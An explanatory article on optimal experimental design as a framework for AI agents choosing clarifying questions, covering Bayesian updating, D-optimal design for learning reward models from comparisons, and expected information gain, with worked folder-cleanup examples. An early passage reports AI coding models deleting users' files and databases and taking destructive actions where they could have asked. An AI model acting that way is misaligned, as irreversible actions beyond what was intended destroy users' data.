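# Optimal experimental design as a framework for AI systems that ask clarifying questions

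## Clarifying questions as experiments

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that deals with choosing which data to collect. A researcher who can take only a few measurements must decide in advance which doses to test or where to put a sensor, and the theory provides criteria for ranking the options. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024), a survey of the field, uses "experiment" broadly enough to include a run of a computer simulation. A question put to a person can also count as an experiment, so AI researchers have borrowed the criteria for systems that must decide whether to ask about an unclear instruction, and what to ask.

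An overseer might tell an AI agent, here a language model that can run commands on a computer, to "clean up the project folder". The overseer knows what the result should look like, but the request conveys very little of that knowledge. The overseer may want consistent file names, in any of several styles. They may want the old drafts deleted, or they may be keeping them for a reason that appears nowhere in the folder. Even if the agent does one of these jobs competently, it may not be the job the overseer wanted.

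Real agents face requests of this kind. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers a coding model, warns that a simple instruction such as "clean the folder" can mask commands that destroy data. OpenAI tested whether its coding models preserve a user's changes and avoid destructive actions; the new model scored 0.76, against 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex. In July 2026 the OECD's incident monitor listed a worse case under the heading *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted to "a handful" of deletions and attributed them to a mishandled directory variable, which is an execution error rather than a misunderstanding of the request. But the system card for GPT-5.6 also describes the model taking destructive actions where it could have asked the user. OpenAI reports that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly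 less likely to take such actions.

### From the laboratory to the folder

An ordinary experiment shows how the parts of the theory correspond to the parts of the agent's problem. Chaloner and Verdinelli (1995), in *Bayesian Experimental Design*, describe a laboratory at the University of Minnesota that measured the potency of batches of a drug. In a typical run, the staff gave each of six equally spaced doses to ten mice. A week later they counted the survivors to estimate the dose at which a mouse has an even chance of dying. They had picked the doses for convenience, so other doses might have taught them more. They also had the results of 54 similar experiments, which gave them a good idea of where the answer probably lay before they dosed any mice.

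| Part | Symbol | Drug laboratory | Folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | θ | possible values of the half-lethal dose | possible wishes of the overseer |
| Prior | p(θ) | spread of the 54 earlier estimates | belief after reading the request |
| Design | x | the doses | the question |
| Outcome | y | deaths at each dose | the answer |
| Response model | p(y \| θ, x) | chance of each death count, given potency and doses | chance of each answer, given the wish and the question |
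| Action | a | reporting a potency | renaming, deleting or keeping files |

*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) also treats questions as designs and answers as outcomes, in the game of 20 Questions, where a player finds a hidden object by asking yes-or-no questions. The game ends when the player names the object, but an assistant has to act on what it learns. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds this step. It models the exchange as an assistance game, in which the person and the assistant share one reward but only the person knows the intent on which the reward depends. The assistant holds a belief over possible intents, revises it after every message, including the original request, and then compares the value of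 asking with the value of acting.

Bayes' rule does the revising. After question x and answer y, the new probability of a hypothesis θ is

p(θ | y, x) = p(y | θ, x) · p(θ) / p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the overall probability of that answer, the sum of p(y | θ, x) · p(θ) over all the hypotheses. Statisticians call the belief before the answer the prior and the belief after it the posterior. The response model also goes by the name of likelihood.

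Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that it may delete the drafts, and asks: "Do you still need the old drafts?" People answer such questions in a hurry. Let the response model be that an overseer who is happy to lose the drafts answers "no" 95% of the time, while an overseer who wants to keep them answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no", without much thought, the other 20%. Then:

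- The probability of hearing "no" is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875. After a "no", the probability that the agent may delete the drafts is 0.855 / 0.875, or about 0.977.
- The probability of hearing "yes" is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.125. After a "yes", the probability that it may delete them is 0.045 / 0.125 = 0.36.

The expected answer barely changes the agent's belief, while the surprising one reverses it. Weighted by the probability of each answer, the two posteriors average to the prior of 0.9. They must, because an agent that could predict which way the answer would move its belief on average should have moved it already. The response model matters as much as the prior. If the agent had assumed that overseers always answer this question accurately, a "no" would have made it certain, and it would have ignored the remaining 2.3% chance of destroying something the overseer wanted.

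The posterior then becomes the prior for the next step, in which the agent can ask another question or stop and choose an action a. To choose an action, it needs a utility U(θ, a), which measures how good the action is if θ is what the overseer wants. It averages U(θ, a) over its current belief about θ and takes the action with the highest average.

### The folder in numbers

A fuller version of the example has two unknowns, independent of each other. One is the naming style. There are four candidates, all equally likely, and choosing a wrong one costs 1. The other is whether the agent may delete the old drafts, to which the agent gives a "yes" with probability 0.9. The losses on the drafts are lopsided:

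| | Overseer wants the drafts deleted | Overseer wants the drafts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes them | 0 | 100 |
| Agent keeps them | 2 | 0 |

Four possible styles and two possible preferences about deleting the drafts give eight hypotheses. Each of the four that allow deletion has probability 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, and each of the four that forbid it has probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. An action combines a choice of style with a choice to delete or keep the drafts, so there are also eight actions. The utility U(θ, a) is minus the sum of the losses from the two choices. If the agent picks a wrong style and keeps drafts that the overseer wanted deleted, the utility is −3. If it picks the right style but deletes drafts that the overseer wanted to keep, the utility is −100. The unit is arbitrary, but the loss from asking a question must be measured in the same unit to be compared with these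 losses.

The agent could ask "Which naming style do you want?" or "May I delete the old drafts?" To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that the overseer, unlike the hurried one above, would answer both truthfully, so the response model assigns probability 1 to the true answer and 0 to every other.

These figures are invented, but the pattern is common. The agent knows almost nothing about the style and is fairly sure about the drafts, but a style mistake only means renaming some files again, while a mistake with the drafts may be irreversible. A criterion based only on uncertainty can therefore lead to a different first question than one that accounts for losses.

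### Three families of criteria

The theory grew out of early twentieth-century work by Ronald Fisher and his collaborators on how to lay out agricultural trials. In 1943, Abraham Wald formally defined the efficiency of a design. Huan and colleagues date most of the core ideas to the middle of the century, when Jack Kiefer began naming the competing criteria with the letters still used today.

D-optimality chooses the set of questions that maximises the determinant of the information matrix, a table of how precisely the data pin down each unknown parameter. This makes the region of uncertainty around the parameters as small as possible. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960) described the criterion as already "often adopted". Their paper, *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proves its best-known theorem. If an experimenter may divide the observations among the settings in any proportions, the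 designs that maximise the determinant are exactly those that minimise the largest variance of the fitted model's predictions. The same experiment can therefore give both good parameter estimates and good predictions across all settings.

Expected information gain ranks questions by how much, on average, their possible answers would reduce entropy, a measure of uncertainty expressed in bits. The British statistician Dennis Lindley proposed it in 1956, borrowing entropy from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. He intended it for experiments meant to learn about the world rather than to reach a decision.

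Value of information ranks questions by how much the answer is expected to improve the agent's decision. The idea goes back to Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, which applied utility and subjective probability to the economics of sampling, and to a 1966 paper by the decision analyst Ronald Howard.

By 1995, when Chaloner and Verdinelli reviewed the field, different criteria for choosing an experiment looked like special cases of one scheme. Following Raiffa and Schlaifer and later work by Lindley, they describe design as a two-part decision in which one chooses an experiment, sees the data, and then chooses a final act. The value of an experiment is the utility of the best final act, averaged over the data the experiment might produce. José Bernardo had shown in 1979 that information gain fits this scheme when the final act is to report a probability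 distribution over the unknown and the utility function meets a reasonable constraint. In the standard linear model with normally distributed errors, maximising information gain amounts to a Bayesian version of D-optimality.

The choice among the families depends on how the answer will be used. Bernardo argued for information because scientists seldom have a clear idea of the utility of their results. That is a good reason for a scientist who publishes an estimate for readers with their own purposes, but a weaker one for an agent that is about to delete a particular set of files.

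### Asking in advance and asking in turn

An agent can send the overseer several questions at once, or it can ask one, read the answer and then choose the next. Statisticians call the first approach a fixed or batch design and the second a sequential or adaptive design.

Adaptive questioning reduces the number of questions an agent asks. Suppose the agent needs to know whether it may delete the drafts and, if not, where to move them. A fixed list has to include both questions. An adaptive agent asks about the new location only if the overseer refuses deletion, which has probability 0.1, so it asks 1.1 questions on average instead of 2. The fixed list has the advantage of interrupting the overseer only once.

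Adapting the plan to earlier results gains nothing in one well-known setting, where each outcome is a linear function of the unknowns plus Gaussian noise of known size, and the prior is also Gaussian. The spread of the posterior then depends, under the formulas in Huan and colleagues, only on which measurements the experimenter took and not on their results. A complete plan drawn up in advance is therefore as good as one revised along the way, by any criterion computed from that spread. Clarifying questions rarely meet these conditions. In the worked update above, one answer left the agent at 0.977 and the other at 0.36, so the same next step is unlikely to be sensible after both.

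Adapting well takes computation. The best first question may teach little by itself but set up a very good second question, so the agent has to look ahead to find it. With ten yes-or-no questions to choose from and three turns to plan, there are 10 × 9 × 8 possible sequences of questions and eight patterns of answers to each, for 5,760 paths in all. Most methods for language models avoid this computation by being myopic, which means choosing each question as if it were the last. Hartmann and colleagues list myopia as a common limitation of methods that compute information gain during the conversation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also limit their estimates to a single step ahead, since planning the whole conversation exactly is intractable.

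### What the criteria need

Before an agent can choose a question this way, someone must supply a set of hypotheses, or parameters that stand in for one, along with candidate questions and a response model. Without the response model, the agent cannot work out what it would learn from an answer. It also needs a prior, except under the classical form of D-optimality for linear models. Value of information additionally requires utilities, so someone must decide, for example, whether losing the drafts is a hundred times as bad as a wrong naming style or only ten times.

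In a laboratory, much of the information needed to design an experiment comes from physics or past runs. Even so, in 1995 Chaloner and Verdinelli found almost no cases where anyone had formally applied Bayesian methods to a real scientific experiment before running it. This information is harder to get for requests in ordinary language. There are too many possible intents to list, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a small set that a language model proposes and scores. They also use a language model to simulate the user's replies, and they assume that users answer every question they are asked.

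Huan and colleagues also make the standard assumption that the prior is independent of the design. This is clearly true for a drug, because the potency of a batch does not change when the laboratory picks different doses. The assumption is less reliable for people. An overseer who had never thought about naming styles may form a preference only when offered four of them, in which case the question has helped create the preference it was meant to uncover.

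Bayes' rule can only redistribute probability among the hypotheses on the agent's list. If the overseer wanted the folder compressed and sent to a colleague, and the list doesn't include that possibility, no answer about styles or drafts will lead the agent to it.

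## D-optimal design for learning a reward model from comparisons

The folder example has eight hypotheses, few enough to list, but many preferences come in degrees. An overseer may care a lot about consistent file names and a little about having few subfolders. A reward model represents such preferences as a function that scores every outcome. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of the outcome's features, and the unknown θ is the list of weights.

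In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The comparisons are expensive, so several research groups have used D-optimal design to choose which ones to request. Most of the evidence on D-optimal questioning therefore comes from collecting training data, not from agents that ask questions in the middle of a task.

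### The information matrix

Suppose first that the overseer answers with a number. A question shows an outcome, and the vector x lists how much of each feature that outcome has. The answer is y = xᵀθ + noise, where xᵀθ is the weighted sum and the noise has the same spread for every question. If the agent spends a share π(x) of its questions on x, the information matrix is

M = Σ π(x) x xᵀ.

After n answers with noise variance σ², the least-squares estimate of θ has covariance matrix σ²M⁻¹/n. The values of θ that fit the answers about equally well form an ellipsoid around the estimate. The length of each axis is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue of M. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so the ellipsoid's volume is proportional to 1/√det M and shrinks as the determinant grows. If the agent asks only about file names, one eigenvalue is zero, so the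 determinant is zero and the ellipsoid extends to infinity in the direction of the subfolders.

Suppose an agent is learning the weights of two features and has three possible questions: (1,0) shows an outcome with only the first feature, (0,1) one with only the second, and (0.5,0.5) one with half of each. An equal split between the first two questions gives a matrix with 0.5 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, so the determinant is 0.25. An equal split among all three gives a determinant of 1/6, and the agent would need about 22% more answers to shrink the ellipse to the same size. The mixed question is less efficient, even though it involves both features, because its signal is weaker against the same noise and it informs the agent only about the sum of the two weights.

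D-optimality is one of several ways to turn the matrix into a single number. In the example all of the usual criteria favour the same equal split, but they part ways if the agent measures the second feature in units ten times smaller, so that the second question becomes (0,10) and the third (0.5,5):

| Criterion | What the design minimises | Share of the first question, old units | New units |
|---|---|---|---|
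| D | volume of the ellipsoid | 50% | 50% |
| A | average variance of the parameters | 50% | 91% |
| E | variance in the least certain direction | 50% | 99% |
| G | largest variance of a predicted answer | 50% | 50% |

Although the overseer and the questions are the same as before, an A-optimal or E-optimal agent now asks almost only about the first feature. As Huan and colleagues point out, D-optimal designs do not change under any invertible linear change of the parameters, a property most other criteria lack. This matters for reward models whose features come from inside a neural network, because the scale of those features has no particular meaning.

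### Certifying and computing a design

D-optimal and G-optimal designs are the same by the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, which also gives a quick test of optimality. If the model has d parameters and the candidate questions span all d directions, a design is D-optimal exactly when the largest value of xᵀM⁻¹x over those questions equals d.

The quantity xᵀM⁻¹x is the variance of the predicted answer to x, up to a constant factor. Its π-weighted average over the questions is d for every design with an invertible M, so its maximum is at least d, and a design whose maximum equals d is optimal.

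For the equal split on (1,0) and (0,1), the three values are 2, 2 and 1. The largest equals the number of parameters, so the design is optimal, and the agent can drop the mixed question without trying any other split. For the equal split on all three questions, the values are 2.5, 2.5 and 1. The largest exceeds 2, so this design is not optimal, and the two questions with values of 2.5 need more weight.

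The Frank-Wolfe algorithm turns this into a procedure:

1. Start with some spread over the candidate questions, such as equal shares.
2. Compute M and the value xᵀM⁻¹x for every candidate.
3. Stop if the largest value is close enough to d.
4. Otherwise, scale all shares down by the same factor and give what this frees to the question with the largest value. Choose the amount that raises det M the most, and return to step 2.

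Starting from equal thirds, the first step moves a sixth of the total to (1,0), and the second moves about a quarter to (0,1). The mixed question's share falls from 33% to 28% and then to 21%. Even with millions of candidates, some optimal design uses at most d(d+1)/2 different questions, where d is the number of parameters, so two parameters need at most three.

The shares rarely correspond to whole numbers of questions, so the agent has to round them or draw questions at random in those proportions. A greedy method avoids this by picking one question at a time. Adding a question x to an unnormalised matrix H multiplies det H by 1 + xᵀH⁻¹x, so the method picks the question with the largest xᵀH⁻¹x.

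Both methods need an invertible matrix, which an agent cannot get from the answers alone if it can ask only three questions about a reward model with ten parameters. The Bayesian version of the criterion, which coincides with information gain in the linear-Gaussian case, solves this by adding the inverse of the prior covariance to the information from the answers.

### Choices instead of scores

People find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to give a score. The usual response model for such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the overseer prefers A to B with probability

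p = 1 / (1 + e^(−xᵀθ)).

Here x is the difference between the features of A and those of B, so xᵀθ is the difference in utility. The information matrix becomes

M(θ) = Σ π(x) p(1 − p) x xᵀ.

The new factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no answer. It is 0.25 when the overseer is equally likely to choose either response, and about 0.045 when the utility difference is 3, so that the overseer picks the better response 95% of the time. For the same x, the first comparison gives more than five times as much information as the second.

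Near-ties are not always the best questions. When two responses are nearly identical, the overseer is about equally likely to choose either, but x is close to zero, so the answer provides almost no information about θ. With a single parameter, the information is p(1 − p)x², which peaks where the utility difference is about 2.4 and the overseer chooses the better response 92% of the time. The best x is therefore 2.4 if θ is 1, but 0.8 if θ is 3. If θ is 3 but the agent believes it is 1 and asks with x = 2.4, it gets less than a tenth of the information it would have gotten with x = 0.8.

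The best design thus depends on θ, the quantity the agent is trying to learn. Huan and colleagues describe several ways to handle this. The agent can design for its best guess of θ, collect answers, re-estimate and design again. It can also average the criterion over a prior or design for the least favourable θ. Most researchers working on human feedback either leave out the weights and fix the plan in advance, or re-estimate θ as the answers come in.

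### Plans fixed in advance

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, took the first route with a method called Dope. Each question is a list of K answers, which the overseer either scores or ranks. They extended the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem from single vectors to lists, so Dope can compute the optimal shares once, before anyone has answered, and then draw lists in those proportions. For scored lists, they proved that the largest squared prediction error on any list shrinks in proportion to d²/n, up to logarithmic terms. Uniform sampling has no such guarantee, because it will rarely draw a list with a feature that only one list in a thousand contains.

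In tests on 2,000 questions from each of two public datasets, Dope needed far fewer rounds of ranking than its closest competitor to order the answers equally well. It took 150 rounds rather than 500 on the Nectar dataset, and 300 rather than 1,000 on Anthropic's preference data. Mukherjee and colleagues simulated the rankings with a preference model fitted to each dataset instead of collecting them from people, so the feedback was guaranteed to follow the response model that Dope assumes.

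*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) presents ODPO, a method that uses Frank-Wolfe to select pairs of responses and sends them to the labellers in one batch. Scheid and colleagues judged the method by its regret, which is the reward lost on the worst prompt in the pool by taking the response that the learned model ranks highest. After T comparisons, the expected regret is at most of order d/√T, apart from a logarithmic factor. They also proved that no method can improve on that order in the worst case, so halving the guaranteed regret takes about four times as many comparisons.

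The paper reports no experiments, and its guarantee requires at least d² comparisons, where d is the number of features. A reward model built on the 3,072 features of Google's Gemma-7b would need 9.4 million comparisons before the guarantee applied. The guarantee also requires the whole pool of prompts in advance. If prompts arrive one by one, the only prompt that depends on a certain parameter may come last, and no choice of earlier comparisons can help estimate that parameter.

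Both groups could leave out the weights, p(1 − p), without losing much because they assumed that utilities are bounded. If two responses never differ by more than 2 in utility, the weights stay between 0.105 and 0.25, and treating them as constant does limited harm. If differences can reach 6, the smallest weight is about 0.0025, a hundredth of the largest.

### Plans that follow the answers

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the weights and re-estimate them. After a small initial set of comparisons, their algorithm fits θ, uses it to compute p(1 − p) for every candidate, asks for the comparison that raises the determinant the most, and fits θ again. They proved that the design becomes D-optimal for the true θ as the number of answers grows without limit.

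The algorithm also chooses whom to ask. Each overseer has a rationality parameter β for each topic, which multiplies the utility difference in the Bradley-Terry formula, so a person with a high β picks the better response more reliably. The weight of a comparison becomes β²p(1 − p). A less reliable overseer can be more useful to ask. When the utility difference is 3, an overseer with β = 1 gives a weight of 0.045, while one with β = 2 gives only 0.010, because the second overseer's answer is almost certain in advance. The first overseer makes more mistakes, and their frequency helps the algorithm estimate the size of the difference.

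Liu and colleagues tested the parts separately. In a simulation with five parameters, the algorithm chose 1,000 of 10,000 comparisons, and they measured the average distance between the estimated and true θ. In a second test, they trained reward models on 5,000 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset of human ratings, using features from Gemma-7b. Each reward model picked one of two to four responses to each question. The last two columns give the average human score of these picks when the algorithm chose comparisons in batches of 50 or 100.

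| Choice of comparisons | Choice of overseer | Distance from true θ | Score, batches of 50 | Score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | D-optimal | 1.25 | 69.74 | 69.78 |
| random | D-optimal | 2.16 | 69.33 | 69.11 |
| D-optimal | random | 1.48 | 68.45 | 68.43 |
| D-optimal without weights | random | 1.84 | 68.76 | 68.73 |
| random | random | 3.30 | 68.71 | 69.27 |

In the simulation, most of the gain comes from choosing the comparisons well. On the human ratings, D-optimal comparisons with randomly chosen overseers did worse than a fully random selection at both batch sizes. The full algorithm still did best, but it beat random selection by only 1.0 and 0.5 points. Shrinking the confidence ellipsoid is less useful in this second test because it has 3,072 features, fewer than two comparisons for each, and no guarantee that the preferences are linear in them. The simulation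 has only five features, and they generate the preferences.

The two routes have also produced conflicting results about re-estimation. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, leaving out the weights increased the error from 1.48 to 1.84. But Mukherjee and colleagues mostly found it harmful to re-estimate θ once during a run of 500 simulated comparisons. Their fixed plan had a maximum prediction error of 15.8, compared with 19.8 when they re-estimated after 400 comparisons and 100.4 when they re-estimated after 100. A design computed from the true θ, which no real agent could use, had an error of 9.2. The share of wrongly ordered pairs varied less, from 9.2% with the true θ to 10.7% with the fixed plan and 14.2% with the early re-estimate.

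So the weights help if the agent knows them, but using a rough estimate can be worse than using no weights. Mukherjee and colleagues had 36 parameters and revised the design once, while Liu and colleagues had five and revised it after every answer. An agent that asks a person a handful of questions is closer to the first case.

### Other training methods and longer behaviour

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton et al., 2025) adapts D-optimal design to DPO. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) reports that this adaptation avoids computing the determinant directly and has a worst-case guarantee on the error of the estimated log-odds of each preference.

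The methods so far choose from a pool of existing responses, but a robot, or an agent that acts over many steps, has to produce the behaviour it wants to ask about. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) handles this by having the agent draw a random θ from a distribution that is wide wherever the agent is uncertain. The agent learns to act well under that θ, and the overseer compares the result with behaviour from the previous round. Over T rounds, the total reward lost grows in proportion to d^1.5 √T, up to logarithmic terms and a factor for how lopsided the choices can be.

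In the basic method, the agent asks the overseer for a comparison in every round. In a second version, the agent collects a batch of behaviour pairs and uses greedy optimal design to select which to show the overseer. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues report that the second version performs about as well as the basic method with significantly fewer questions, and that it is competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning in which the agent receives the true reward.

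### Precision where it is not needed

Zhao and Jun argue that D-optimality and G-optimality are the wrong goals for learning preferences. Both criteria depend on the width of the confidence interval around each utility difference, but not on where the interval lies. For example, an agent might estimate one difference at 2.0 ± 1.5 and another at 0.1 ± 0.3. The first interval is five times as wide, but only the second contains zero and so leaves unclear which response the overseer prefers.

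Their greedy rule subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the half-width of its interval and picks the comparison with the largest result. Here that gives −0.5 for the first comparison and 0.2 for the second, so the agent asks the second. They prove how many answers this can save when there are d comparisons, each about its own parameter, and every utility difference is 1 except for one small difference ε. A G-optimal rule keeps cycling through all the comparisons until the hardest is settled, which takes on the order of d/ε² answers. Their rule stops asking about the easy ones and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 answers against 200. A D-optimal design also splits its questions equally in this example, so the criticism applies to it too.

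The advantage on real data is smaller. Zhao and Jun trained reward models on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, 50 comparisons at a time, and averaged the results of 50 runs. Models trained with their rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than models trained with five alternatives, including D-optimal design, which did well early and then improved little. They attribute this to D-optimal design not using the answers, but the version they tested recomputes p(1 − p) from the current estimate, so the answers do affect it, though only through the weights. They also used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two other reward models judged the picks. Their rule beat every alternative, but its gains over D-optimal design were among the smaller ones, and some confidence intervals in the experiment included zero.

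The weight of the objection depends on how the reward model is used. If it only has to choose between responses like those in the pool, the correct sign of each reward difference is enough. In RLHF, the language model is then trained to produce responses with high reward, including kinds that nobody compared, so an error that was harmless in the pool can become important. Liu and colleagues defend D-optimality on similar grounds, arguing that a parameter direction the data barely constrain may lead to wrong rankings.

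### What the determinant leaves out

D-optimality treats every direction of θ alike, whether or not it affects what the agent will do. If every folder layout open to the agent has the same number of subfolders, the overseer's preference about subfolders cannot change the agent's choice, but a D-optimal agent in the two-feature example would still use half its questions to learn that preference. Statisticians have variants that target only certain parameters or combinations of parameters, but someone must choose these in advance. Later criteria derive them from the agent's possible behaviour.

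The method also takes the features as given. In the language-model experiments, they come from a pretrained network with its last layer removed, and only the weights on top are unknown. If these features cannot express what the overseer cares about, more answers will shrink the ellipsoid around a wrong value, and the problem will not show up in the determinant. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They obtained good results in a simulation where one feature depended on θ, and they propose replacing fixed features with the gradient of a neural reward model, but they have no guarantees for that case.

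D-optimal design needs a vector x for each question, and each answer must be a number, a ranking or a choice. An agent can fit "Which of these two layouts do you prefer?" into this form once it has built both layouts. "What are the old drafts for?" has no such vector, and the reply might be a sentence about an audit next month, which matches no feature in the model.

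## Expected information gain: the question that most reduces uncertainty

The question "What are the old drafts for?" has no feature vector, but an agent may still have some idea of how the overseer would answer. An overseer who needs the drafts for an audit will probably mention the audit, and one who has forgotten about them will probably say so. Expected information gain (EIG) is the average reduction in entropy from an answer, and computing it requires only these predictions and a prior over the hypotheses.

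The entropy of a belief is H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ). It is zero if the agent is certain and 3 bits if the agent considers eight hypotheses equally likely. In the folder example it is 2.47 bits, with 2 bits from the four equally likely naming styles and 0.47 bits from the drafts, which the agent is already 90% sure it may delete.

### Two forms of the same quantity

The definition compares the entropy before the answer with the average entropy after it:

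EIG(x) = H(θ) − Σ p(y | x) H(θ | y, x).

To compute it, the agent goes through the possible answers, updates its belief on each one by Bayes' rule, and averages the entropies of the resulting posteriors. Writing the entropies out as logarithms turns the difference into a single average,

EIG(x) = Σ p(θ) p(y | θ, x) log₂ [ p(θ | y, x) / p(θ) ],

where the sum runs over all hypotheses and answers. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in the brackets equals p(y | θ, x) / p(y | x). Substituting this and splitting the logarithm gives the second form:

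EIG(x) = H(y | x) − Σ p(θ) H(y | θ, x).

The first term is the agent's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the agent already knew what the overseer wanted. This form is often easier to compute, because a question may have thousands of relevant hypotheses but only a few possible answers, and the agent doesn't have to work out any posteriors. BED-LLM, a method for choosing a language model's questions, uses this form.

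The second term matters because an answer can be unpredictable without being informative. Suppose the agent asks, "Should I start with the left-hand subfolder or the right-hand one?" and the overseer, who doesn't care, picks one at random. The agent considers both answers equally likely, so the first term is 1 bit. But they are also equally likely under every hypothesis, so the second term is also 1 bit and the EIG is zero.

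Some methods leave out the second term. Huan and colleagues show that this is harmless when the noise in the answer is the same for every design and every value of θ, since the second term is then constant. Sensor noise may meet this condition, but the noise in people's answers rarely does, because people find some questions much harder to answer than others.

EIG is never negative, and it is zero only if the answer is independent of θ. It stays the same if the agent relabels its hypotheses or rescales its parameters. It cannot exceed the entropy of the answer, so a yes-or-no question has an EIG of at most 1 bit.

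### The folder in bits

| Question | Entropy of the answer | Expected entropy given the wish | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which naming style? | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| May I delete the drafts? | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| The same, with one answer in ten wrong | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Which subfolder first? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The first two rows assume truthful answers, so the second term is zero. In the third row, the overseer answers wrongly 10% of the time, regardless of what they want. The probability of a "yes" is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the answer has an entropy of 0.68 bits, of which 0.47 is noise.

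The first form gives the same result and shows how each answer changes the entropy. After a "yes", the agent is 98.8% sure that it is allowed to delete the drafts, and the entropy falls to 0.10 bits. After a "no", it considers both possibilities equally likely, and the entropy rises to 1 bit. The expected entropy is 0.26 bits, which is 0.21 less than before the question. An answer can therefore leave the agent more uncertain than it was, even though the question reduces uncertainty on average.

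An agent that maximises EIG asks about the naming style first. With truthful answers, that question has more than four times the EIG of the one about the drafts. If the overseer also gets the style wrong one time in ten, its EIG is still 1.37 bits. The losses do not affect this ranking because they do not appear in the formula.

The ranking of questions depends on the target variable. If the agent only needs to determine whether it may delete the drafts, the naming question provides zero bits of information about that. Huan and colleagues give a physical example in which an experimenter places one sensor to study a substance spreading from an unknown source. The best position for locating the source is quite different from the best position for predicting the later concentration at a particular spot.

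### The link to D-optimal design

For the linear model from the previous section, EIG has an exact formula. Let the overseer's scores be y = Xθ + noise, where each row of X is the feature vector of one question and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². Let the prior on θ be Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ₀. The entropy of a Gaussian is ½ log det of its covariance matrix, plus a constant that depends only on the number of parameters. The posterior covariance is (Σ₀⁻¹ + XᵀX/σ²)⁻¹ whatever the overseer answers, so the constants cancel and

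EIG = ½ log det Σ₀ + ½ log det(Σ₀⁻¹ + XᵀX/σ²) = ½ log det(I + Σ₀XᵀX/σ²).

The agent's questions affect only the determinant of Σ₀⁻¹ + XᵀX/σ², which is the quantity that a Bayesian D-optimal design maximises.

For a single question x, the formula reduces to ½ log(1 + xᵀΣ₀x/σ²). Suppose both weights have a prior variance of 1 and the noise variance is also 1. The question (1,0) then gives 0.5 bits, and the mixed question (0.5,0.5) gives 0.29. Once the agent has asked (1,0), asking it again would add only 0.29 bits, while (0,1) would still add 0.5. The agent therefore divides its questions between the two features, as the D-optimal design does.

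### Estimating it

With eight hypotheses and a few answers, an agent can compute EIG exactly. If θ is continuous and the answers are choices between two options, there is usually no exact formula, so the agent has to draw samples. The standard method, nested Monte Carlo, works as follows:

1. Draw a θ from the prior and simulate an answer y to the question.
2. Draw M more values of θ and average the probability of y under each of them. This average estimates p(y | x).
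3. Subtract the logarithm of this average from log p(y | θ, x).
4. Repeat all of this N times and average the results.

The estimate in step 2 is correct on average, but its logarithm is too low on average, because underestimating a probability lowers the logarithm more than overestimating it by the same amount raises the logarithm. The method therefore tends to overestimate EIG. For the drafts question with one answer in ten wrong, the true EIG is 0.21 bits. The EIG estimate averages 0.46 bits with M = 1 and 0.24 bits with M = 10, no matter how large N is.

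*Efficient Bayesian experimentation using an expected information gain lower bound* (2015) reports that the bias is generally proportional to 1/M, with a factor that depends on the design. *Simulation-based optimal Bayesian experimental design for nonlinear systems* (2011) points out that raising every estimate equally would do little harm, because the best question would stay the same, but the bias can differ a lot between questions. For "Which subfolder first?" every sampled hypothesis gives the same probability, so the estimate is exactly zero even with M = 1.

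Removing the bias takes a lot of computation. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) shows that both N and M must grow for the estimate to converge, and that for smooth functions M should grow with the square root of N. *Prediction-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Design of Physical Experiments Informed by Computer Models* (2026) uses the same split. For a million evaluations in total, this means roughly 10,000 outer samples with 100 inner samples each. Halving the typical error then takes eight times as much computation, compared with four times for an ordinary average.

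A question with a fixed list of answers avoids most of this computation. The agent can go through the answers one by one instead of simulating them, which turns the nested problem into a separate ordinary average for each answer. Rainforth and colleagues prove that the error then shrinks at the same rate as in an ordinary average. Their proof requires a function with a bounded slope, which the logarithm has only if no answer's probability gets too close to zero. The reduced computation is a practical reason to offer the overseer a few options. An agent can't list every possible reply to "What are the old drafts for?", but it could sort the replies into a few kinds.

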